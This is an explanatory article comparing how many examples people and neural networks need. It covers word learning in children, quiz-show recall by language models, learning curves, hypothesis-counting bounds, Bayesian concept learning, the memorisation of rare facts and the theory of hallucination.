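# How many examples people and machines need: learning abstract concepts and memorising facts

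## What sample efficiency is and how examples are counted

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance on a task. People learn many new ideas from a few examples, while neural networks have usually needed far more. Yet the largest language models, which are neural networks trained on text, can recall more facts than any person.

The best-known evidence about people comes from word learning. Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, had nursery-school teachers use an unfamiliar word in ordinary talk with three-year-olds. A teacher would point to two trays, one of them olive green, and ask for "the chromium one", not the red one. A week or so later, about half of the 19 children had kept something from that single use, for instance that chromium is a colour, or that olive has a name of its own. This evidence is thin, because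 although 8 of the 19 picked olive when asked for chromium, so did 6 of 20 children who had never heard the word. After two more uses, ten weeks on, only one child had learned the word completely. One use seems to give some children a rough idea of a word's meaning. Vasilyeva, Knyazeva and colleagues (2025), in *Neurophysiological evidence of single-shot semantic mapping in the developing brain*, found that preschool children's brains responded differently to new words after a single pairing with a new object, though the behavioural studies they review disagree about how long such learning lasts.

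On trivia, by contrast, machines do better than people. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, found that winners of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row, answered 62% of the clues and got 92% of those right. Noever and McKee (2026), in *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, gave 300 randomly chosen clues to Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from the company Anthropic, and it got 96% right. The comparison favours the model a little because contestants also have to beat each other to the buzzer, but it is hard to attribute the whole gap to that. Noever and McKee also tested a far smaller model, a 9-gigabyte file, on all 529,939 clues in a 41-season collection, and it answered 67% of them. It was trained on 18 trillion tokens, the units of text a language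 model processes, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word.

### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a learner's performance against the number of examples it has had. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) traces the idea to 1885, when Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how people forget memorised material. It then describes studies of telegraph operators in 1899 and of aircraft factories in 1936, where each doubling of total output cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction.

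Sample efficiency is a reading taken off such a curve, and the reading depends on the height at which one takes it. Here is an invented learner that halves its errors with every tenfold increase in examples:

| Examples | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 97.5% |

The number of examples a learner needs depends on the accuracy required, so any comparison of two learners has to name an accuracy level. Suppose one learner reaches 80% accuracy after ten examples and 95% after a thousand, while a second stays at 50% for its first hundred examples and reaches 99% by its thousandth. The first learner is at least ten times as efficient at reaching 80%. The second is more efficient at reaching 99%, because the first would need roughly 210,000 examples to get there.

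Real curves come in many shapes. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that no single formula fits them all; some learners even get worse for a while as data accumulate. The shape also depends on the task as much as on the learner, and Novikov shows why with a very simple model. Imagine a learner that masters each situation the first time it meets it and never forgets. If situation *k* turns up with probability *p_k*, the share of future encounters that will still catch the learner out after *n* encounters is

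Σ *p_k* (1 − *p_k*)^*n*.

With 100 equally common situations, that share falls exponentially, to 37% after 100 encounters and 5% after 300. If a few situations are common and a great many are rare, the same learner improves much more slowly. In one such case that Novikov plots, halving the remaining errors takes four times the experience. So a long, slow curve may result from many situations being rare and be little evidence about the learner. Novikov acknowledges that the learner is also limited because nothing it masters ever helps it with a situation it has not met.

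### How a language model learns

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Present-day networks have from a million to a trillion weights. Training means changing the weights to improve the output, and the network stores everything it learns in them.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. This process repeats over a huge body of text. Each encounter with a particular example or fact is an exposure, so a network that goes through a thousand sentences four times has had a thousand examples and four thousand exposures.

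Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller set of examples, usually for one kind of task. To measure how small that set can be, Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters separately on 30 tasks, from law and medicine to customer inquiries, using between 50 and 5,000 examples each time. Accuracy jumped after 50 examples on some tasks, but on others it barely moved until the model had seen many more, and then rose sharply. The model's performance before fine-tuning poorly predicted which pattern a task would follow. To compare tasks without picking one target level, Je and Raffel average performance over all the data sizes, which is equivalent to measuring the area under the learning curve. This is a fair summary, although two quite different curves can have the same area.

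In reinforcement learning, a network learns from scores instead of copying correct answers. It attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, treats this as an inefficient way of manufacturing data, because a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single task, whereas a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice.

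With in-context learning, the user puts examples or instructions into the model's input, and the model uses them in what it writes next. Its weights don't change, so it retains nothing once that input is gone. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a leading model will often learn a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once.

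### Three counts

These ways of learning give three things to count. Total data is everything a learner has received since birth or since the start of training. People need far less of it than models do, and *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the difference at a factor close to a million. New-skill data is the extra data that an already educated person or an already trained model needs to learn one more skill. In-context examples are the ones in the model's input. People have no exact counterpart to these, because nobody can keep a person's long-term memory fixed while showing them examples. An experimenter who gives a person and a model the same five examples is therefore matching the person's new-skill data with the model's in-context examples.

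Much of the disagreement about sample efficiency arises because people count examples differently. The same essay says that teaching a model each new professional skill takes hundreds of human experts, who write worked examples and marking schemes, while an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. The LessWrong post points to models that learn a notation from one example. Both can be right, because the essay is about changing a model's weights and the post is about putting examples in its input.

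Driving is the standard example. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and counting only this new-skill data makes people look like very fast learners. But the teenager has already spent 16 years seeing, moving about and watching other people behave. At 14 waking hours a day, that is some 80,000 hours, about four thousand times the practice. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that people therefore don't learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but fine-tune on driving after a pretraining run of roughly two decades.

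The count matters just as much for a machine. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to drive in a simulator. Copies of it shared the road for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, with a reward for reaching the destination and a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. These rewards don't specify which local customs to follow, and networks trained this way can learn to drive safely with each other in ways that people find alien. So the team added 30 minutes of recorded human driving and penalised the network for straying too far from it. They tested it on 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users repeated the recorded movements of real people. The network caused collisions at a rate of 0.7%, compared with 2.1% for the version with no human data and 1.6% for a rival system that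 had learned mainly by imitating 52 days of recordings.

Whether this was fast learning depends on which driving is counted. The network needed a fortieth as many hours of human driving as the teenager needs, but its total driving amounted to most of a human lifetime. The half-hour figure also leaves out the real recordings that supplied the simulator's maps and starting positions. Each scene lasted only nine seconds, far shorter than a driving test.

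Counting examples properly does not close the whole gap between people and machines. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that the teenager's 16 years of experience plus driving practice amount to a thousandth or less of the data that Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in a comment on the LessWrong post that nobody has a general learning algorithm that could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. In that comparison, the person and the machine get roughly the same amount of total data and of data on the new skill, and the person still does better.

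### The question in cognitive science

Cognitive scientists have pressed this question on AI researchers for years, and *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) did most to shape its current form. Neural networks had begun to match people at recognising objects and playing video games, and Lake and colleagues asked whether the networks had also matched people at learning. One example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops across ice floes to build an igloo. A well-known network played for about 924 hours, almost 500 times the two hours a professional player practised, and got less than a tenth of the professional's score. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on video and matched the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice.

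Those numbers are now out of date. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites a 2024 system, EfficientZero V2, that beat the human average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each, though it still did badly on some games that call for long exploration. Lake and colleagues also report an exchange with a reviewer that is still relevant. The reviewer objected that the person and the network were not doing the same task, because the person had years of relevant experience and the network started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, because people never start from scratch and the thing to explain is what they bring with them and how it speeds up learning. What a learner knows or assumes before it sees the first example is usually called a prior.

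The colour-word studies show how much prior knowledge can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Carey and Bartlett found that three-year-olds who knew very few colour words did as well with "chromium" as those who knew nine or more. They contrast this with a 1978 dissertation by Rice, in which 11 children of about the same age who knew no colour words needed an average of 85 trials to learn to say "red". The two figures are not strictly comparable, because saying a word on request is harder than partly remembering it, but the difference between 85 trials and one is still large.

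### Abstract concepts and arbitrary facts

How much a prior helps depends on what is being learned. An abstract concept is a rule or relation that applies to cases the learner has never seen, such as "same shape" or "powers of two". Someone who has realised that 2, 8 and 32 are all powers of two can say straight away that 1,024 belongs with them. An arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, is one that nobody can work out from other information, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help with learning another's.

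Most real tasks involve both learning concepts and memorising facts. The link between olive green and the word "chromium" is an arbitrary fact, because nothing about the colour suggests the sound, but knowing that the word covers every olive thing, including trays and coats, takes a concept. Driving also involves both. A learner has to be told that a red octagon means stop, which is a convention, while the way stopping distance grows with speed is a rule. Even quiz questions can require more than recall. Ferrucci and colleagues quote a *Jeopardy!* clue from a category called Rhyme Time, "It's where Pele stores his ball", to which the answer is "soccer locker". A contestant needs to know which game Pelé played and also has to find two words that rhyme. Noever and McKee's small model got 88% of science clues right but only 58% of wordplay clues.

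Facts also differ from one another, mainly in how often they come up. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 freely available models on multiple-choice quiz questions and found them strong on science and encyclopedic topics but weak on popular culture and current affairs. When a task mixes rules with facts, its learning curve can rise steeply at first, as the learner picks up the rules. It can then rise slowly for a very long time as the learner learns what researchers call the long tail, the many facts that each appear only rarely in text.

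## Why a rule takes few examples and a list of facts takes many

Learning theory explains part of the difference between rules and facts without reference to brains or neural networks. Examples teach a rule by eliminating other rules. If a learner knows only that a set of numbers contains 16, the set could be the even numbers, the square numbers or the numbers below 20, and each further example removes some of the possibilities. The number of examples needed therefore depends on how many possibilities there were to begin with.

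### Counting the possibilities

Learning theorists call each possibility a hypothesis, and write H for the set of all hypotheses that a learner considers. The lecture notes of Schapire and Mittal (2013), *Theoretical Machine Learning*, prove that a learner has enough examples once

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Here m is the number of examples, |H| is the number of hypotheses, and ln is the natural logarithm. The learner chooses ε (epsilon), the share of new cases it may get wrong, and δ (delta), the acceptable risk that an unlucky batch of examples leaves it with a rule worse than that. If both are 0.05, the theorem guarantees at least 95% accuracy with a probability of at least 95%. The guarantee requires that the true rule is in H, that the learner picks a hypothesis that fits every example, and that the examples are independent random draws from the same source as the cases the learner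 will face later.

A hypothesis that is wrong on more than 5% of cases has less than a 95% chance of fitting one random example, so its chance of fitting 338 in a row is below 0.95^338, or about 1 in 34 million. If the learner started with a million hypotheses, the chance that any of the bad ones fits all 338 examples is at most a million times as large, or about 3%. So any hypothesis that fits them all is probably right on at least 95% of cases.

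Because the formula uses the logarithm of |H|, doubling the number of hypotheses adds only about 14 examples at these settings. This makes it natural to measure a rule by its description length, the number of bits needed to state it. With 20 bits we can describe 2^20 different rules, about a million, and about 340 examples are enough to learn any of them. A list of 1,000 arbitrary facts, each with 1,024 equally likely answers, takes 10 bits per fact, or 10,000 bits in total. There are therefore 2^10,000 possible lists, and the formula gives about 139,000 examples.

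These figures are the number of examples that will be enough even in the worst case, and a learner may need far fewer. There is also a minimum, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Twenty examples could pick out one rule from a million only if each eliminated half of the remaining hypotheses. An example of an arbitrary fact can carry all 10 of that fact's bits, but it gives no information about any other fact.

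| | One 20-bit rule | 1,000 facts of 10 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 2^20 | 2^10,000 |
| Fewest examples that could settle everything | 20 | 1,000 |
| Examples that guarantee 95% accuracy, 95% of the time | about 340 | about 139,000 |

### The number game

People often need far fewer examples than the guarantee requires. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), Tenenbaum asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. They saw one or more numbers that the program accepts, then rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 others. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers similar ratings, though they rated 8 slightly higher than 9, and 17 slightly higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two as almost certain to be accepted and all other numbers as almost certain not to be, although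 "even numbers" and "numbers under 80" also fit those four examples.

Tenenbaum explains this with Bayes' rule. The probability of a hypothesis after seeing the examples is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by its likelihood, which is the probability of seeing those examples if the hypothesis is true. Up to 100 there are six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and 50 even numbers. If the program picks its examples at random from the numbers it accepts, 16 has a 1 in 6 chance of being picked under "powers of two" and a 1 in 50 chance under "even numbers", so it is about 8.3 times as likely under "powers of two". Each further power of two multiplies this ratio by 8.3, and after 16, 8, 2 and 64 it is about 4,800. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle: among the hypotheses that fit the examples, those that cover fewer numbers gain on those that cover more with every example.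 The course notes *Bayesian Concept Learning* describe it as a way of avoiding suspicious coincidences, since four random even numbers would hardly ever all be powers of two.

Likelihood alone would favour the wrong rule, though. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" also fits all four examples, and because it contains only four numbers, its likelihood is five times as high as that of "powers of two". Nobody in the experiment chose a rule like that, and the reason is the prior. Tenenbaum's model has 5,083 hypotheses: 5,050 are unbroken runs of numbers, such as 20 to 30, and the other 33 are simple mathematical rules. Each group gets half of the prior probability, so a mathematical rule starts at about 1.5% and the average run of numbers at about 0.01%. The model doesn't include rules with arbitrary exceptions. A prior that favoured short descriptions would have much the same effect, because "powers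 of two except 4 and 32" takes longer to state.

To predict whether the program accepts a new number, the model adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it. After one example, many hypotheses have some probability, so the predictions are vague. After four powers of two, one hypothesis has nearly all the probability. These predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, and a version that used only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood accounted for 47%.

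Learners take longer to settle on one answer when the hypotheses overlap more. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, people still gave graded ratings that fell off two or three numbers beyond the examples, because four examples barely separate "16 to 23" from "15 to 24", which are almost the same size. Rectangles overlap in the same way, and people needed about 50 examples when Tenenbaum used them as concepts. People learn words for familiar things more as they learn powers of two. After seeing three photographs of dalmatians, each labelled with the same made-up word, people took the word to mean dalmatians, although "dogs" and "animals" also fitted.

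For 5,083 hypotheses, the formula in the previous section guarantees success after 231 examples, but people in the number game needed four. The formula requires more because it treats all hypotheses as equally plausible and checks only whether each one fits the examples, without favouring those that cover fewer numbers.

### When the prior is wrong

A prior changes how many examples a learner needs, reducing the number if it is accurate and increasing it if it is mistaken. Suppose a learner starts out considering "even numbers" a million times as likely as "powers of two". Each example multiplies the odds in favour of "powers of two" by 8.3, so seven examples are enough to make it the more likely rule.

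Leaving the truth out of the prior altogether is much worse. A learner with no notion of powers will settle on "even numbers" after 16, 8, 2 and 64. It will then be wrong about 44 of the 50 numbers it accepts, and further powers of two won't correct it, because they are all even. Being told that 10 doesn't belong would expose the mistake, but the learner may then have no hypothesis left that fits.

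The lecture notes *PAC Learning* (2025) give a weaker theorem for this situation. It requires (1/(2ε²))(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) examples, which is about 3,500 for a million hypotheses at the settings used above, or ten times as many as before. It guarantees only that each hypothesis's error rate on the examples will be within five percentage points of its true error rate. A learner can then find roughly the best hypothesis it has, though that hypothesis may still have a high error rate.

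Having almost no prior is also a problem. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the number game to o1-mini, a 2024 model from OpenAI, using 255 sets of examples that people had already judged. Given a single number such as 43, people extended the concept to nearby numbers or to numbers with a shared property, but o1-mini mostly accepted only 43. The version of Tenenbaum's model that fitted o1-mini best had no prior and chose the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. Under the size principle, that is always the smallest set that fits, which after one example is the example itself. With four examples, o1-mini's answers were about as close to the full Bayesian model as people's were. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the result is better evidence about what a prior does than about what language models can do now.

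### More concepts than examples

With a good prior, people can even learn more concepts than they see examples. Earlier experiments had taught people three categories from two examples, and 22 concepts from four, but with the help of fuzzy labels or elaborate verbal descriptions. In *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples*, Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed most of that help. They showed people pictures of four aliens and taught them eight made-up words. For each word, a "local expert" pointed at the aliens it applied to. For instance, "zorp" applied to the third and fourth aliens, the two with round bodies.

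There are 2^k ways to divide k examples into those a word applies to and those it doesn't. Learners can't tell a feature from its opposite, such as "dashed" from "not dashed", unless they know which one a word is likely to name, so Sucholutsky and colleagues count half as many learnable words, 2^(k−1). For four aliens, that is eight words. Eight features, each present or absent, can combine into 2^8 = 256 aliens, so someone who has understood all eight words can describe 252 aliens they have never seen.

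On average, the 48 people who took the lessons worked out 65% of the words. They then described 40% of the new aliens with all eight features right, compared with 20% for people who saw the same four labelled aliens without the word-by-word lessons. Blind guessing would succeed once in 256 tries. The average participant fell well short of the ceiling of 256 concepts, though those who had learned the words best came much closer. Participants could look at the pictures and their own notes throughout, so the task tested inference and barely tested memory. OpenAI's o1 model scored 76% with the lessons and 50% without them, on a measure where chance was about 50%.

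The result doesn't conflict with the counting argument, because the four aliens came with 32 yes-or-no labels. There are about ten million ways to match eight words to eight visible features, allowing for each feature or its opposite, and picking one takes about 23 bits. The task was this small because people already saw the aliens in terms of body shape, dashed lines and filled-in tips. Almost half the people still worked out "yolm", which applied to all four aliens and so had no contrasting example, perhaps because they assumed it was the same kind of word as the others.

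### Arbitrary facts have to be met one at a time

None of this would help anyone guess a ninth word, because the link between "zorp" and roundness is arbitrary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines facts as arbitrary when each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers, independently of the answers to all other questions. Knowing one answer therefore doesn't help predict another, so each fact takes at least one exposure.

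Random draws also often repeat facts the learner has already met. The learner in Novikov's simple model, which never forgets a fact, needs about 3,000 draws to meet 95% of 1,000 equally common facts. Meeting all 1,000 takes about 7,500 draws on average (1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000)). The last few facts take the longest to find, because once 999 are known, only one draw in a thousand brings the missing one, so finding it takes 1,000 draws on average. The 139,000 examples given by the general formula are nearly 50 times as many as this learner needs to reach 95%, but even this learner needs far more than a handful.

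Meeting every fact takes longer when some are rarer than others. Many things in language roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. If the 1,000 facts follow it, the rarest turns up about once in 7,500 draws, and meeting all of them takes about 41,000 draws. All of these figures assume that one exposure is enough to learn a fact, which is often untrue of both people and neural networks.

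### Why learners have to memorise rare cases

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, shows why it can be a mistake for a learner to ignore cases it has met only once and concentrate on patterns. Most categories contain a few common kinds of thing and a great many rare ones. Pictures of birds, for example, show different species from different angles. A kind that appears once in a collection of 50,000 pictures might make up about one in 50,000 of all pictures, in which case it will probably matter again. It might also be an outlier that will hardly ever recur. A single example isn't enough to tell which, so a learner has to remember the outliers as well to benefit from remembering the useful cases.

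Feldman counts a training example's label as memorised if the trained model gives it correctly but would probably get it wrong had that example been left out of training. If 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. With ten possible labels, the best possible learner gets about 15% of new cases wrong, and the error rate of a learner that doesn't fit the one-off examples is about seven percentage points higher.

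Some experiments support this. Feldman points to training methods that protect privacy by limiting how much a model can depend on any one example, which makes memorising single labels nearly impossible. A model trained this way read 98% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.2% under ordinary training. On photographs of house numbers, which vary much more, accuracy was 82.7% compared with 92.8%. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments on images and text also support the theory, although memorising can make a model worse when many of the labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can also combine memorised cases to deal with new mixtures of rare features.

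### Facts seen only once

A learner can estimate how much of the long tail it has missed, using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The probability that the next draw will be a new fact is approximately the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of draws so far. For example, after 1,000 draws from 1,000 equally common facts, about 368 facts will have come up once, so the estimate is about 37%. About 368 others won't have come up at all, so the true probability is also about 37%.

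Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use this to explain why language models state plausible falsehoods (hallucinations). A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and pretraining pushes a language model towards the same property. A calibrated model has to give some probability to facts it hasn't seen, because new facts keep turning up in text. But its training data doesn't show which unseen claims are true, and nearly all of them are false. For example, 364 of the 365 possible birthdays for a person are wrong. If the model generates text according to its own probabilities, the rate at which it states false facts will therefore be at least about the fraction of facts that appear only once in its training data. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthdays in that data appear only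 once, a model straight out of pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The exact theorem subtracts corrections of about two percentage points from that 20% for a calibrated model that has read 100 million statements about birthdays. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down almost to this limit. In simulations by Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*), the rate of invented facts rose with the share of facts seen once, as the theory predicts.

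Despite the theorem, a model can avoid inventing facts by answering "I don't know" whenever it hasn't seen a fact in training, though it will then no longer be calibrated in the sense the theorem requires. Later stages of training can move a model in this direction, but no training can teach it a birthday that appears nowhere in the data. The theorem doesn't apply to facts that follow from a rule. Kalai and Vempala's example is 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right without having seen it, once it has learned to compare numbers.

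Many facts are only partly predictable, and a prior can help a little with these. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained language models to propose chemical formulas with particular properties, and changes to DNA that would alter how active a gene is. They checked the proposals against results that appeared after the models' training data ended. Chemistry and biology make some unseen answers more plausible than others, and the models found some of the correct ones. Models whose training data contained more facts seen only once made more discoveries, which suggests that training on such facts made them more likely to propose answers they had not seen. Some of these proposals will be wrong. If half of the plausible candidates are true, a model will make, on average, one false proposal for every discovery.

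Prior knowledge helps much less with birthdays. Someone who knows the calendar and exactly how births are spread over the year can narrow a stranger's birthday down to about 365 dates, but their guess will still be wrong more than 99% of the time. In the number game, prior knowledge reduced the number of examples needed from hundreds to four, but for a list of 1,000 birthdays, even the best prior cannot reduce it much below 1,000.

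## People and neural networks learning the same rules and concepts

People usually need far fewer examples to learn a new rule than a neural network trained from scratch, and fewer than a language model fine-tuned on the examples. But a language model given the examples in its input can need fewer than people do.

### History: shapes and handwritten characters

Fleuret, Li and colleagues (2011) made up 23 problems for *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test*, each with a hidden rule that sorts black-and-white pictures of random outlines into two groups. In one problem, the two outlines in a picture are identical in the first group and different in the second. In another, the group depends on whether one outline lies inside or outside the other. Twenty people saw the pictures one at a time, guessed each one's group and then learned the answer, while all the earlier pictures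 stayed on the screen. They worked out the rule in 397 of 460 attempts, after about six pictures on average.

The machine was a standard learning program of its time, not a neural network. It combined many simple measurements, such as the number of black pixels in part of the picture. With ten pictures from each group, it did no better than guessing. With 10,000 examples, its error rate fell below 10% on 11 problems but stayed above 25% on six. Some of its successes came from clues that Fleuret and colleagues had left in by accident. For example, black pixels are more spread out when one outline lies outside the other, and measuring that spread alone was enough to sort 91% of the pictures correctly.

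The comparison slightly overstates how well people did, because the average of six pictures leaves out the 63 failed attempts. The program was also at a disadvantage because it had no way to represent "inside" or "identical", which adults understand before they start. Later machines had better starting points. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) cites work on same-or-different problems in which networks trained from scratch relied on quirks of their training pictures, while networks pretrained on other images generalised better. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) concluded that networks might not need feedback connections for visual reasoning tasks, although earlier researchers had suggested they did.

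In the best-known test of learning from one example, published in 2015, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum showed people a handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 candidates. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time. A program that represents a character as a series of pen strokes, and had studied 30 other alphabets, chose wrongly 3.3% of the time, and the better of two neural networks did so 8% of the time. By 2017, Snell, Swersky and Zemel had trained networks on many such one-example problems and reduced the error rate to about 4%, though on an easier version of the test that mixed characters from different alphabets.

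### Networks trained from scratch

Adults have a lifetime of practice with handwriting, so one-example learning of characters may mainly show what they already know. Nam and McClelland (2021) raised this objection in *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?* and chose a less familiar skill, a technique for solving Sudoku puzzles. In Sudoku, every row, column and 3×3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. For example, if a row still needs a 3 and all but one of its empty cells share a column or box with a 3, the row's 3 must go in the remaining cell.

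Nam and McClelland recruited 271 people and screened out those with Sudoku experience. Each person completed a tutorial on one puzzle, did 25 practice puzzles with an explanation after every mistake, and then attempted 64 test puzzles. For each person, the row or column to fill, the cell to fill and the set of possible answer digits stayed the same throughout practice but changed in the test.

Only 88 people, about a third, learned the technique well enough to count as solvers. Nam and McClelland estimate that 32% of solvers were using a correct method on the first practice puzzle and 93% by the tenth. New digits did not affect solvers' accuracy or speed. Switching from rows to columns reduced their accuracy to 85% at first and made them about 25% slower over the first 16 puzzles, but the effect soon faded. Of the people who had taken both algebra and geometry at high school, 44% became solvers,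 compared with none of the 40 who had taken neither.

The network used a design that other researchers had built for Sudoku. It learned from the same narrow range of puzzles, with correct answers but no explanations. It needed 300 different puzzles, and tens of thousands of exposures to them, to become as accurate as the solvers. It then solved puzzles with new positions almost perfectly but failed every puzzle with new digits.

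The network generalised to new positions but not to new digits, because its designers had made it apply the same weights to every cell but not to every digit. When Nam and McClelland extended the sharing to digits, the network coped with new digits as well, and it needed only 25 different puzzles, the same number that people practised on. It still needed 40,000 exposures, about 1,600 for each puzzle. A better prior therefore closed the gap in examples but left a very large gap in exposures. The main weaknesses of the comparison are that people received explanations and the network did not, and that it uses the third of people who succeeded to represent everyone.

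A network can do well on a task that follows a rule without having learned the rule, by using statistical patterns that the rule produces. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023, *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*) tested for this with a game. A 7×7 grid hides a pattern of red tiles, and the player uncovers tiles one at a time, trying to find all the red ones while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. Each of the eight sets of grids followed its own rule. In one set, for example, the red tiles formed a rectangle, and in another they formed a shape and its copy.

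For every set, Kumar and colleagues also made a matched set with similar statistics that did not come from the rule. They trained a separate network to predict any tile from the other 48. Then they used its predictions to recolour each tile of a random grid in turn, repeating the process 20 times. The matched grids had about as many red tiles as the originals, and neighbouring tiles had the same colour about as often.

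Eight hundred people took part, 50 for each of the 16 sets, and each played 24 grids without any training. The main network played two million practice games on a set before its test. People did better on the grids made by rules than on the matched ones, while the network did better on the matched ones. People beat the network on seven of the eight rules. The network beat people on seven of the eight matched sets, although its overall lead there was not statistically significant. Three other kinds of network, with eight million practice games each, also did better on matched grids. In some cases, a network that had practised only on grids made by a rule did better on matched grids, which it had never seen, than on new grids made by the rule. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the networks had learned the statistics.

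There were exceptions. The network did better on rule-made rectangles and crosses than on their matched versions, and people did no better on symmetrical grids than on matched ones. The study is better evidence about prior knowledge than about learning, because people already know what a rectangle is and only had to recognise one. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the matched grids may contain regularities that suit networks, because a neural network produced them.

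Young children bring less schooling to such tasks, though they have strong expectations of their own. Qiu and Leong taught 24 children aged five to seven six made-up categories, such as "modis", which they defined by shape, size or surface pattern. For each category, a child saw six pairs of pictures for six seconds each. The experimenter named the category on one, three or all six of the pairs, and for the rest just said "Look at these!" The child then had to pick out the members of the category among 12 new pictures. An image-recognition network learned from the same kinds of pairs, going over them 200 times. These are the shares of correct answers when the pairs made the defining feature easy to isolate:

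| Feature that defines the category | Children, one labelled pair | Network, one labelled pair | Children, six labelled pairs | Network, six labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 53% | 96% | 80% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% | 100% | 90% |
| Size | 69% | 91% | 100% | 90% |

Children needed only one label when shape or pattern defined the category. Across the whole experiment, extra labels did not reliably help them, whereas the network improved with more labels. Children did better than the network on shape and pattern, but the network did better on size, especially when the pairs also differed in other ways. With those harder pairs, the network scored 100% on size, while children scored between 48% and 62% however many labels they got. Children seem to start by assuming that a new noun refers to a shape, which is wrong when size defines the category.

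Each of these percentages comes from only about eight children, so differences of ten points mean little. The network also had an advantage over the children on the pairs without a label, because its training signal still included whether the two pictures belonged to the same category.

### Variety and repetition

What a learner takes from its examples also depends on how varied they are, and this variety can affect people and networks in similar ways. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, studied 530 people and some very small transformers, the type of network that underlies language models. Each question showed a picture in the middle of a ring of seven other pictures and seven digits. One picture in the ring matched the one in the middle, and the correct answer was always the digit three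 steps clockwise from that match. Participants weren't told the rule, but they could work it out or memorise which digit went with which picture.

In the first experiment, four groups of 30 people did the same task with different amounts of repetition. One group saw all the pictures equally often. For the most repetitive group, each picture's frequency was inversely proportional to the fourth power of its rank, so the most common picture would have come up in roughly nine questions out of ten. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield then tested whether people could apply the rule to new pictures, and tested their memory with old pictures whose match was missing from the ring. Guessing would have been right about 10% of the time.

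| Training | Rule, on new pictures | Memory, on old pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures equally common | 86% | 7% |
| A few pictures very common | 17% | 97% |

The transformers showed the same pattern, scoring nearly perfectly on one test and near chance on the other. Both people and transformers switched from learning the rule to memorising at about the point where frequencies follow Zipf's law. Only 4% of the people and 7% of the transformers learned both, and those transformers did poorly on both. In a later experiment, a mixture of varied and repeated pictures led both people and transformers to learn the rule and the individual answers. People, but not transformers, also did better when the varied examples came early.

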